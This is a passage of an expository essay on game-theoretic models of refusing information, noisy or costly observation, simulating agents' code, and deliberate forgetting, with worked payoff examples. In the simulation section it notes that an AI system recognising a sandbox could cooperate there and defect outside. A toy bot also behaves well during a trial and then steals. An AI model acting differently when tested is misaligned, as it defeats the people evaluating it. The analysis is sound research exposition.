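Whitmeyer's decision-maker chooses what she sees. More often someone else decides what information to offer, and the players can only accept or refuse it. Economists call the problem of deciding what to offer "information design". Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, drop the standard assumption that players look at whatever the designer sends them. In their model, the designer first commits to a way of sending each player a private signal about some unknown fact. Each player then chooses whether to look at its signal or ignore it. The players make this choice simultaneously and can't reverse it, and everyone sees what the others chose before acting.

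One of their examples is an auction for internet service. A government agency needs one of two technical solutions, each equally likely, and can publish a report showing which one it needs. Before the auction, a small company can invest in one solution or neither. A large company only chooses between a high and a low bid. The small company's payoff is listed first.

| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
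|---|---|---|
| **Small company invests in the right solution** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Small company does not invest** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Small company invests in the wrong solution** | 0, 0 | -2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one does best to invest in the right solution, whatever the large one bids. The large company expects this and bids low, and each gets 1. If the large company can see that the small one has not read the report, the outcome changes. Investing without knowing the right solution would earn the small company 1.5 on average against a high bid and -0.5 against a low one, while not investing earns it 2 and 0. It therefore does not invest, the large company's best response is to bid high, and each gets 2. The agency, which wanted low bids and the right solution, gets neither. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could prove it has not read the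 report by submitting its bid before the report comes out, or immediately afterwards.

A player must be able to prove their ignorance to benefit from it. If the others could not see who had looked, looking could never hurt a player, for the reason Neyman gives.

To find out what a designer can still achieve, Taneva and Wiseman adapt the Bayes correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of actions and facts that can result when the designer privately recommends an action to each player and every player wants to follow its recommendation. The recommendations may depend on the unknown fact and on one another. Their version, the ignorance-permissive Bayes correlated equilibrium, is stricter. A player who looks receives a list of recommendations, one for each combination of the other players' choices to look or ignore. The action of a player who ignores its signal can't vary with the fact or with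 what the others have learned. And no player can expect to gain by switching between looking and ignoring. Taneva and Wiseman prove that these equilibria yield exactly the outcomes that the designer can bring about through any choice of signals, assuming that the players settle on the designer's preferred equilibrium when there are several.

The option to refuse information matters in two applications that economists had already studied, speculative attacks on a currency and a simple investment game. In both, if the designer sends the signals that would serve the designer best if players were forced to look, there is no equilibrium in which every player chooses to look. In the investment game, players would choose the whole truth over no information, but they refuse the partial information that suits the designer.

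The option to refuse a signal can leave all the players worse off, even when the designer wants to maximise their payoffs. To get player 1 to look at its signal, the designer may need to give player 2 enough information to punish player 1 for not looking. Player 2 still has that information when player 1 does look, and may use it in ways that hurt them both.

In some games, the designer's best outcome requires a player to sometimes ignore its signal, and sending that player an empty signal would not achieve the same outcome. Suppose player 2 is willing to punish player 1 only when both know that player 2 is uninformed. If player 1 has ignored its own signal, it can't tell whether player 2 received an empty one, but it can see player 2 refuse to look and so know that player 2 is uninformed.

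Taneva and Wiseman offer US Forest Service timber auctions as a setting that closely fits their assumptions. Bidders may inspect a tract before they bid, and an extra inspection costs nothing for large companies with their own inspectors, so such a company doesn't save money by skipping one. Taneva and Wiseman do not show that any bidder has skipped an inspection to influence its rivals.

### A well-meaning adviser

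Information can also come from someone who takes no part in the game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call such an outsider a maven, and study which outcomes it can make the players' only equilibrium by choosing what to tell them. In Mattsson and colleagues' model, the outsider is an AI system that sees the true state of the world and then sends whatever message is best for one of the players, the defender. The attacker knows that the AI is there. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in some non-zero-sum games, the defender would be better off without the AI.

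Their first example has two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. The defender's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | -10, 0 | -10, 0 |

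Without the AI, a guess is wrong half the time and averages -4 or -3, depending on the attacker's move, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, which gives the defender 3. With the AI, a correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, whichever move the attacker makes, so the AI always reveals the state privately and the defender always guesses. The attacker expects this and plays L, which gives the defender 2. Having the AI therefore leaves the defender worse off, even though its advice is accurate, private and helpful at the moment it is given.

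If the attacker had not known about the AI, it would have played R, and the defender would have guessed correctly and received a payoff of 4. The defender therefore gets 3 without the information, 2 with it when the attacker knows, and 4 with it when the attacker does not know. Player 1's payoffs in the same three cases of the card game, 3, 2 and 6, follow the same order.

The loss is much larger in the second example, where the AI can speak only in public and can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how hard to attack.

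| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker launches a major attack** | 0, -2 | -10, 3 |
| **Attacker launches a minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Attacker holds off** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether strong or weak. With the AI present, if the defender is strong, the AI proves this to the attacker, because the attacker will then hold off and the defender will get 3. If the AI stays silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. With the AI, the defender therefore gets 3 half the time and -10 the other half, an average of -3.5.

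These constructed games show only that such losses can happen, not how often they do. Both losses depend on the AI being unable to commit in advance to saying nothing. If it could, and the attacker knew, the defender would get 3 in the first game and 2 in the second, the same as with no AI. But in the second game, silence alone can't show that the AI has made this commitment, because the attacker has already learned to read silence as a sign of weakness.

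## Models in which a player chooses whether to look

In Chicken, driver B gets -1 if B sees that driver A has thrown out the steering wheel. If A instead sees B put on a blindfold before A has touched the wheel, each driver must choose without knowing the other's choice, so the game becomes simultaneous.

### What the blindfold is worth

Simultaneous Chicken has three equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver picks at random and goes straight with probability 1/10, which makes swerving and going straight equally good for the other. The other two equilibria are pure, meaning that each driver settles on a single action.

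| Outcome in the mixed equilibrium | Probability | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| A goes straight, B swerves | 0.09 | +1 | -1 |
| A swerves, B goes straight | 0.09 | -1 | +1 |
| Both go straight and crash | 0.01 | -10 | -10 |
| Average | | -0.1 | -0.1 |

B therefore gains 0.9 by covering its eyes. A, who would have got +1 by throwing out the wheel, loses 1.1. Their combined payoff falls by 0.2 because one game in a hundred ends in a crash.

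In one of the two pure equilibria, A goes straight and B swerves, which gives B the same -1 as before. In the other, B goes straight and A swerves, which gives B +1. The model does not determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will reach, so the blindfold does not guarantee B a gain. B need not do worse than when facing a discarded wheel, because swerving always gives B at least -1, but B may be too hopeful that A will swerve and go straight. If s is the chance that A goes straight, going straight gives B 1 - 11s on average, which is worse than -1 once s exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

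If A has not noticed the blindfold, it will throw out its wheel and go straight. A blindfolded B that still goes straight one time in ten then averages -1.9. The blindfold also hurts B if A would never have thrown out its wheel. A might get nervous and swerve early, and if B could see this, it would go straight and safely collect +1.

### A dispute about blindfolds

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), a blog post on advanced AI, raises the concern that agents who care only about consequences will hurry to commit before they learn of each other's commitments. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a commitment is useless unless its maker can credibly communicate it. The other side can prevent that communication by committing not to look. In the game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out the steering wheel,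 and if both drivers are blindfolded, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel.

Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold blocks the view in only one direction, since the other driver can still see the wearer. He compared wearing one to making a commitment, because the wearer binds itself to act on what it already believes and hopes the other driver will notice and adjust. (He was discussing agents that decline to simulate each other, but the point also applies to cars.) The payoffs support him, since the blindfold helps B only if A learns of it before throwing out the wheel, so B, like A, has a reason to hurry. B can also still throw out its own wheel in A's sight, as Kahn's driver did, unless A is blindfolded too.

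Wentworth suggested that a blindfolded driver could do better by adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves but can't show whether that car still has a steering wheel. He argued that if both drivers had blindfolds and scanners, they would be playing ordinary Chicken again, with no reason to throw out a wheel. Kokotajlo answered that a driver with a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. Wentworth disagreed, because a driver with only a blindfold can still swerve and has less data for avoiding a crash. He said that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows you have given it up.

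Whether the scanner harms its owner depends on when it reports. If it reports after the other driver's last chance to swerve but before its owner's, silence means that the other car is going straight, so the owner has to swerve. In this case, a scanner that detects only swerving reveals as much as watching the other car would. A driver without a scanner who knows this will go straight and get +1. If both drivers can swerve until the end, silence means only that the other driver has not swerved yet, and the scanner does not harm its owner in this way.

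Assume that silence is decisive against a driver without a scanner and that, as Wentworth claims, two drivers with scanners are back in ordinary Chicken, where each gets -0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. Two drivers with only blindfolds also get -0.1 each. A driver then does better without a scanner whether the opponent has one (+1 rather than -0.1) or not (-0.1 rather than -1), so each should visibly leave the scanner at home. Kokotajlo feared that both might do so while expecting the other to have kept one. Both would then go straight and crash.

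### A slightly unreliable view

According to *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995), even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game close to Bagwell's example, with payoffs that resemble those of two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first.

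| | Follower picks small output | Follower picks normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks large output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader picks normal output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's output, the leader picks large output and the follower's best response is small output, so the leader gets 4.80 and the follower 2.40. If the follower sees nothing, normal output gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore picks normal output too, and the leader gets 3.20 and the follower 4.80. This is the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so a follower who could visibly refuse to look would double its payoff. Chicken has more than one equilibrium, so a driver who refuses to look can't count on a similar gain.

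Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong with probability ε. If the follower is sure that the leader has picked large output, it treats a report of normal output as an error and picks small output whatever the report. But then the leader does better to pick normal output, which earns it 6.40. So large output can't be part of a pure equilibrium, however small ε is. Bagwell showed that the pure equilibria of the noisy game are exactly those of the simultaneous game whenever the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions.

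Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that stays close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version, the leader picks large output with probability 1 - ε. The follower always picks small output after a report of "large", and after a report of "normal" it picks small output with probability

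$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

The leader now picks normal output exactly as often as the report is wrong. A report of "normal" is therefore as likely to be true as false, so the follower has a reason to take it into account. The leader averages 4.78 with 1% noise, almost the full 4.80, and still averages 4.60 with 10% noise.

There is also a mixed equilibrium close to the simultaneous outcome, in which the leader picks large output only with probability ε. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players select among equilibria to argue for the equilibrium that favours the leader, and Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects mostly ended up near it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to several leaders and followers. Slight noise can eliminate a particular outcome of the noiseless game, but at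 least one outcome always survives, except in games with specially chosen payoffs.

A follower that damages its own sensor only slightly may gain very little. In the equilibrium that favours the leader, the follower averages 2.40 with a perfect view, 2.41 with 1% noise and 2.48 with 10% noise. Refusing to look at all would give it 4.80.

Completely hiding some of the leader's actions can be just as useless to the follower. In Conitzer (2016), *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the leader might be a security agency whose patrols an attacker can watch for months before acting. The agency can build a reputation for choosing among its visible options with particular probabilities.

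| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower can observe nothing, the leader plays a, which is its best action whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is B, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the follower can observe everything, the leader builds a reputation for playing a half the time and b the other half. The follower is then willing to play A, and the leader averages 6.5 while the follower averages 0.5.

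Suppose now that the follower can tell the top two rows from the bottom two but can't tell a from b or c from d. The leader can no longer credibly play b, since it would gain by switching to a and the follower wouldn't notice. Its best option is to play a and d equally often, while the follower divides its choices equally between A and B. The leader's average falls to 3.5, but the follower still gets only 0.5. To get 1, the follower would also have to give up its ability to tell the top rows from the bottom rows.

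### Paying to look

Followers may also have to pay to see the leader's action accurately. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) studies this problem in games where a leader acts first and a follower replies. Suppose, for example, that the follower in the two-firm game above can see the leader's output perfectly for 0.08.

If the follower is sure that the leader has picked large output, it has no reason to pay to look. It picks small output without looking, and the leader then does better by picking normal output. The only pure equilibrium is again the simultaneous one, in which nobody looks and the follower gets 4.80.

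There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps its whole advantage. The leader picks normal output 5% of the time. When it does, a follower who looks gains 1.60 by switching from small to normal output, so looking is worth 0.05 × 1.60 = 0.08 on average, which equals its price. The follower looks half the time and otherwise picks small output without looking. The leader then earns 4.80 whichever output it picks, and the follower averages 2.44. A price on looking therefore protects the follower only if the players settle on an equilibrium in which the leader usually picks normal output.

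In some games, the leader has no such remedy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard models, including competition on quantity and competition on price with differentiated products, a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe it at all. The result depends on full rationality, and commitment regains its value if the players sometimes make mistakes. The example of the two firms suggests why. If the leader meant to pick large output but slipped more than 5% of the time, looking would be worth more than 0.08 to the follower, so the follower would look.

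Luck, like mistakes, can preserve the value of commitment when observation is costly. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compare two kinds of rivalry. In their contests, the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, and commitment is worthless if observation costs anything at all. In their tournaments, the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was but not the effort itself, and commitment keeps its full value if the cost is small enough. This is probably because a follower who has correctly predicted the leader's effort learns nothing by checking it, but can't predict how effective it turned out to be.

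In Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower in a contest can pay for a more or less precise signal of the leader's move. The model always has a mixed equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value, and the leader earns more there than in the standard contest, where the follower sees the leader's move perfectly.

### Looking by running a copy

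An agent that has another agent's source code can simulate that agent to see its choice in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this for a deduction from its payoff. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and plays a best response. The simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it.

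In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage the money. If the system cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can first pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox, and she will then trust it only if it cooperates there. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

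| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it blindly** | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | -7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks out. Simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets 25 on average whether it cooperates or defects. Alice gets 16.25 on average whether she trusts or simulates, because simulating saves her 100 in the 7% of cases where Bobble defects, which exactly covers the cost of simulating. Both do better than the 0 they would get if she walked out.

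Lowering the cost of simulation would not make Alice simulate more often. Her rate of 5/6 keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't bear the cost. If the cost fell from 7 to 3, Bobble would defect 3% of the time instead of 7%. If it rose above 20, simulation would be worthwhile only if Bobble defected so often that Alice would do better to walk out.

Alice's problem is the opposite of driver B's. She would like to prove that she always looks, since Bobble would then always cooperate and she would get 18. She can't prove this in the model, because once Bobble has sent an honest system, she would save money by not checking it.

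Kovařík and colleagues prove that the benefit to both sides extends to what they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could bind itself to an action. Except in some cases with ties, allowing simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any ordinary one, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

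Simulation may be harder than the model suggests. The model leaves out unreliable simulations and cases in which both sides can simulate. The other party might hand over fake code or change the code after sharing it. An AI system that could recognise the sandbox could also cooperate there and defect outside. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as systems grow more capable.

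### When a simulator would rather be unable to look

In zero-sum games, the ability to simulate can only help the simulator, as is true of information in these games generally. In other games it can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, with the simulator's payoff first.

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
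| **Simulator picks up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator picks down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the other player whatever the simulator does. The simulator therefore picks down and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. If the other player expects the simulator to look and respond, left will lead to down, which gives the other player 1, and right will lead to up, which gives it 2. So it picks right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

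The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it becomes fragile, and it disappears if someone pays the simulator to simulate. The simulator can still do worse when simulation has a modest cost. At a cost of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which it simulates half the time and gets 0.9 on average. If the cost is above 2/3, simulation is never worthwhile, and only the equilibrium in which the simulator gets 2 remains. The simulator would therefore have good reason to visibly raise its own cost above 2/3 if it could, perhaps by destroying its copy of the other player's code.

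The ability to simulate can also hurt both sides. In another of their examples, one person proposes a joint start-up to another. If the second accepts, each gets 100, and the second then protects their share with a four-letter password. Guessing the password correctly would raise the proposer's payoff to 200 and leave the partner with -10, but a wrong guess would send the proposer to jail, for a payoff of -999. With 456,976 possible passwords, a guess would almost certainly be wrong, so the partner can safely accept. A proposer who could cheaply simulate the partner would learn the password and steal the money. The partner would foresee this and refuse, and neither would get anything from the project.

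In Chicken, the effect of simulation depends on what would have happened without it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if simulation is subsidised so that the simulator always uses it, only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver survives. With the payoffs used here, the simulator then gets -1. This is 2 less than if it had won, 0.9 less than if the drivers had randomised, and the same as if it had swerved. The simulating driver is in the same position as driver B without a blindfold.

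Some games turn out best when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. If one side would exploit a partner that never simulates, and the other would suffer from a partner that always does, each may refuse to play unless the reduction is large enough to discourage constant simulation but small enough to allow some. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally hard for arbitrary games.

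### Simulators that learn only the odds

A simulated agent might use a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a weaker kind of simulation, which reveals only the probability of each of the agent's actions. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, learning those odds doesn't help the simulator.

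This weaker view destroys the benefit in the simple trust game. In the paper's version, cooperation gives Alice and Bob 20 each, defection gives Alice -100 and Bob 100, and simulation costs Alice 2. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could instead send one that cooperates less often, down to 5/6 of the time, where trusting it gains Alice nothing on average. If she has simulated the robot, she will still trust it, because she can't recover the 2 she spent. But simulating then leaves her worse off overall, so she doesn't do it, and without simulation the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. The paper extends this result to any game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying (provided the simulated player doesn't choose replies that are needlessly bad for both).

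Alice can escape this outcome if she has the option of trusting Bob partially. Suppose this option gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, and gives Alice -25 and Bob 25 if it defects. If the robot's cooperation rate fell below about 88%, Alice would switch from full to partial trust, leaving Bob worse off. In one equilibrium, he therefore usually sends a robot that cooperates at that rate, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice either simulates the robot or gives partial trust without simulating. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17, so both do better than if she had walked out. The weaker kind of simulation can also benefit players in games that combine trust with a need to coordinate.

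Weaker simulation can even be better for both players than the stronger kind when the simulated player needs privacy. In the start-up example, a proposer who learned only that the partner picks a password at random would still have a one in 456,976 chance of guessing it, so the partner could accept. A proposer who had the stronger tool would gain by giving it up, as long as the partner could verify that it was gone.

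## Models of deliberate forgetting

Once a driver in a game of chicken has seen the other car's steering wheel fly out of the window, it is too late for a blindfold, and the driver can only try to forget. Forgetting merges information sets, as a blindfold does.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a player called Dory. In its smallest version, Dory sees a coin land heads or tails. She then has to name the side twice, and gets a payoff of 1 only if she is right both times.

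```
Coin
├─ heads (Dory sees it)
│   ├─ says heads ─ [?] ─ says heads: 1 | says tails: 0
│   └─ says tails ─ [?] ─ says heads: 0 | says tails: 0
└─ tails (Dory sees it)
    ├─ says heads ─ [?] ─ says heads: 0 | says tails: 0
    └─ says tails ─ [?] ─ says heads: 0 | says tails: 1
```

The question marks show where Dory makes her second choice. If she remembers everything, she can tell the four positions apart and gets 1. If she forgets everything after her first answer, the four positions form one information set. Her best strategy is then to answer correctly the first time and guess the second time, which gets her 1/2 on average.

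A player has perfect recall if, for any two positions it can't tell apart, it has known the same things and taken the same actions on the way to both. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. The definition includes actions because remembering them can reveal what the player has forgotten. If Dory forgot the coin but remembered saying "heads", she could work out how the coin had landed.

### What forgetting costs a lone player

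Absentmindedness is the most severe kind of imperfect recall, in which a player cannot tell whether it has already moved. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home (a payoff of 4), the first leads to a disastrous area (0), and missing both means a night in a motel (1). The two intersections look alike, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

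He can't plan to leave at the second exit only. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1. If he exits with probability x at each intersection, he expects

$$4x(1-x) + (1-x)^2.$$

If the driver tosses a coin at each intersection to decide whether to exit, his expected payoff is 1.25. His best strategy without memory is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. With a working memory he would get 4.

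The driver may not even stick to his plan. If he decides at the bar never to exit, then at any intersection he thinks it equally likely that he is at the first or the second. Exiting now looks worth 2, which is better than the motel. He would also want to revise a plan to exit with probability 1/3. Under that plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at any intersection he puts the chance that he is at the first at 3/5. Given that belief, he would rather exit with probability 2/3. The only plan he would not want to revise on the road is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

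Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest a resolution, in which the driver treats only his present choice as open and assumes he will exit one time in three at the other intersection. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues against describing a decision problem so that two points of one journey fall in the same information set. Whichever reply is right, the driver's average payoff is at most 4/3.

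### Measuring the value of recall

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it, where perfect recall restores only what the player once knew. In one of their games, a forgetful player averages 2/3, a player with perfect recall averages 3/2, and a player who can also see a hidden chance event averages 2. The value of recall is 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 9/4. The payoff of 2 is excluded because it depends on information the forgetful player never had. The value of recall is 2 for Dory and 3 for the absent-minded driver.

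For a lone player who plans optimally, the value is never below 1, and it can be arbitrarily large. Only absentmindedness and chance events can raise it above 1. Without either, the player can choose one route through the tree in advance and follow it without remembering anything. As an example of absentmindedness, suppose a player must choose left in the first half of a series of rounds and right in the second half, but forgets everything after each round. Its best strategy is to toss a coin every time. Over ten rounds, this succeeds with probability 1/1,024, while a player with a memory always succeeds.

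Berker and colleagues prove an upper limit that holds for any payoffs on a given tree:

$$\text{value of recall} \;\le\; \max_{z,\,h}\, \frac{\beta(h)}{\alpha(z)}.$$

Here α(z) is an absent-minded player's best chance of making the choices that lead to outcome z, and β(h) measures how widely chance branches from point h onwards. The driver faces no chance events, so β is 1. His best chance of passing one exit and taking the next is 1/4, so the limit is 4, above the actual value of 3.

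### When a better memory hurts

With other players involved, the ratio can fall below 1. Berker and colleagues show this with a game between Alice and an investment bot called Bobble. Alice can walk out or start a free trial. If Bobble cooperates in the trial, it gets access to her money and can then cooperate again or steal it. Alice's smallest payoffs are 0.1 and 0.2 in this example, but they can be any small amounts.

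| | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then steals | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

If Bobble can remember whether the trial is over, it will behave well until the trial ends and then steal. Alice foresees this and walks out, so Bobble gets 0. If Bobble can't remember this, any small probability of defecting applies equally during the trial, when defecting loses it 2, and afterwards, when defecting gains it 1. So it always cooperates, Alice trusts it, and they get 2 and 1. Bobble's poor memory prevents it from behaving well only during the trial, as the simulated AI system in the last section might do in its sandbox.

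Berker and colleagues also find one-player games in which recall seems to hurt the player. This happens only under a loose standard of rationality, which requires each choice to be the best given the player's other choices, even if the whole plan is poor. They regard this as a flaw in the standard and offer a stricter one that removes it.

### A seller who forgets its customers

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) let a player choose to forget, unlike Bobble, whose bad memory isn't a choice. The player can take an imaginary "pill X" once, before any of its moves, to erase selected memories. The pill merges some of the player's later information sets and has no direct effect on payoffs. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see that it did.

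In their clearest example, a customer visits a well-stocked pharmacy on two successive days, wanting one unit each day. The most he would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The pharmacy doesn't know this figure but can learn about it from whether he buys.

If the pharmacy remembers him, it charges 0.30 on the first day. It charges 0.60 on the second day if he bought and 0.30 if he didn't. The customer expects this, so he buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.60 to him. At exactly 0.60, buying at once saves him 0.30 and leaves him nothing to gain on the second day, while waiting saves him the same 0.30 a day later. The pharmacy therefore earns 0.90 from the 40% of customers who buy twice and 0.30 from the 30% who buy only on the second day, for an average of

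$$0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.45.$$

If the pharmacy takes the pill, it treats the customer as a stranger on both days and charges 0.50 each time. He has no reason to hide what he would pay, so he buys on both days if the product is worth at least 0.50 to him, and the pharmacy earns an average of 0.50 over the two days. The customer's average gain over the same period falls from 0.325 to 0.25 because he loses the chance of a low price.

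Schlegel and Sun describe the seller who remembers as "betrayed by your future self". On the second day the pharmacy does best to use what it knows, which scares off customers on the first. Forgetting substitutes for a commitment to fixed prices, which would earn the same 0.50. *Behavior Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* makes the same general point, that a seller may gain if it can commit to ignore a buyer's past decisions. But the gain depends on what the seller could have learned. In *The curse of knowledge*, a monopolist earns more by not collecting coarse information about its customers, but the results differ sharply if it can discover exactly what each past customer would pay.

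### Forgetting as a defence against reputation

Schlegel and Sun also use the pill against threats. A carpet vendor asks $10,000 for a rug and a buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to give way. In the standard model, both pretend to be stubborn and waste time until one of them concedes. If the buyer openly takes a pill that makes him keep forgetting how long he has been bargaining, the vendor can't wear him down by waiting. In one equilibrium, the vendor then accepts $4,000. This result assumes that only the buyer has the pill. If the vendor had one too, each might take it in the hope that the other would concede, and they could end up with no deal.

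In another example, a mafia extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will think it reckless and pay up. An owner who forgets the earlier murders gains nothing, because the mafia would still kill him to impress the others. If all the owners take the pill together in front of the mafia, a murder can no longer frighten anyone into paying more. The mafia then does best to accept low offers. (This would not save the owners from a mafia that really was reckless.)

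### Why forgetting is harder than refusing to look

In all these examples, the other side can see the pill. Real forgetting happens inside a head or a machine, where nobody else can observe it, so it does not commit the forgetter to anything. The pharmacy example shows how much observability matters. The last two rows below extend the example to a customer who is wrong about the seller's memory.

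| Pharmacy | Customer believes that it | Pharmacy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers | Remembers | 0.45 |
| Forgets | Forgets | 0.50 |
| Forgets, after opening at 0.30 | Remembers | 0.37 |
| Remembers, after opening at 0.50 | Forgets | 0.56 |

Forgetting in secret is worse for the pharmacy than not forgetting, because the customer is as cautious as before and the pharmacy has lost the information. The pharmacy profits most by claiming to have forgotten while keeping a hidden record, so that it can offer 0.25 on the second day to anyone who refused to pay 0.50 on the first. A customer who understands this won't believe the claim, and the pharmacy's profit will return to 0.45.

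A promise to forget is harder to make credible than a refusal to look. In a game of chicken, the other driver can see a blindfold, and its wearer has never had the information it blocks. A player who promises to forget has already held the information and may have copied it, told someone or acted on it. That player also knows what the information is worth, and so is more tempted to cheat than someone who never looked.

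### What proof of deletion would require

Showing that one file is gone does not prove that a software agent has forgotten its contents, because the same information may survive in a backup, a log, a summary or another running copy of the agent. It may also have altered the agent's model, the network of learned numbers that produces its behaviour. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a method that tries to remove chosen data from an agent's memory, from material derived from it and from the model's parameters, but classes this joint removal as empirical rather than proven. Any records of the agent's own actions that reveal the deleted fact would also have to go, as Dory's first answer reveals the coin.

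Destroying an encryption key can make many copies of the encrypted data useless. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) uses this "cryptographic erasure" to reconcile permanent public records with the legal right to have personal data deleted. The public record holds only a coded reference to a person, and once the key is gone, nobody can connect the reference to that person. To be sure that the agent had lost the information, a rival would still need to know that it had no second key and no unencrypted copy.

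Schlegel and Sun put more hope in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Such an area can produce an attestation, a cryptographic certificate that shows outsiders which program it is running. If that program deletes its inputs when it finishes, outsiders have some reason to believe the inputs are gone. A related idea is the one-time program, which runs once and then destroys its secrets. In practice one-time programs also need trusted hardware, and attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by studying its timing and memory access patterns. An owner might also save the agent's state before the deletion and restore it afterwards, so the hardware needs a counter that nobody can turn back.

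Even with perfect hardware, an attestation covers only what happens inside that hardware, so it can't show what happened to a copy the agent read elsewhere first. The agent would therefore have to arrange the forgetting before it learns anything, by receiving the information only inside the sealed area and limiting what can leave. This makes credible forgetting much more like refusing to look, and it would do little for an agent that has already seen a threat and wants to forget it. It would suit a buyer who wants to inspect secret information before paying for it, and researchers have begun to try this with AI buyers.

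### Forgetting aimed at one's own later self

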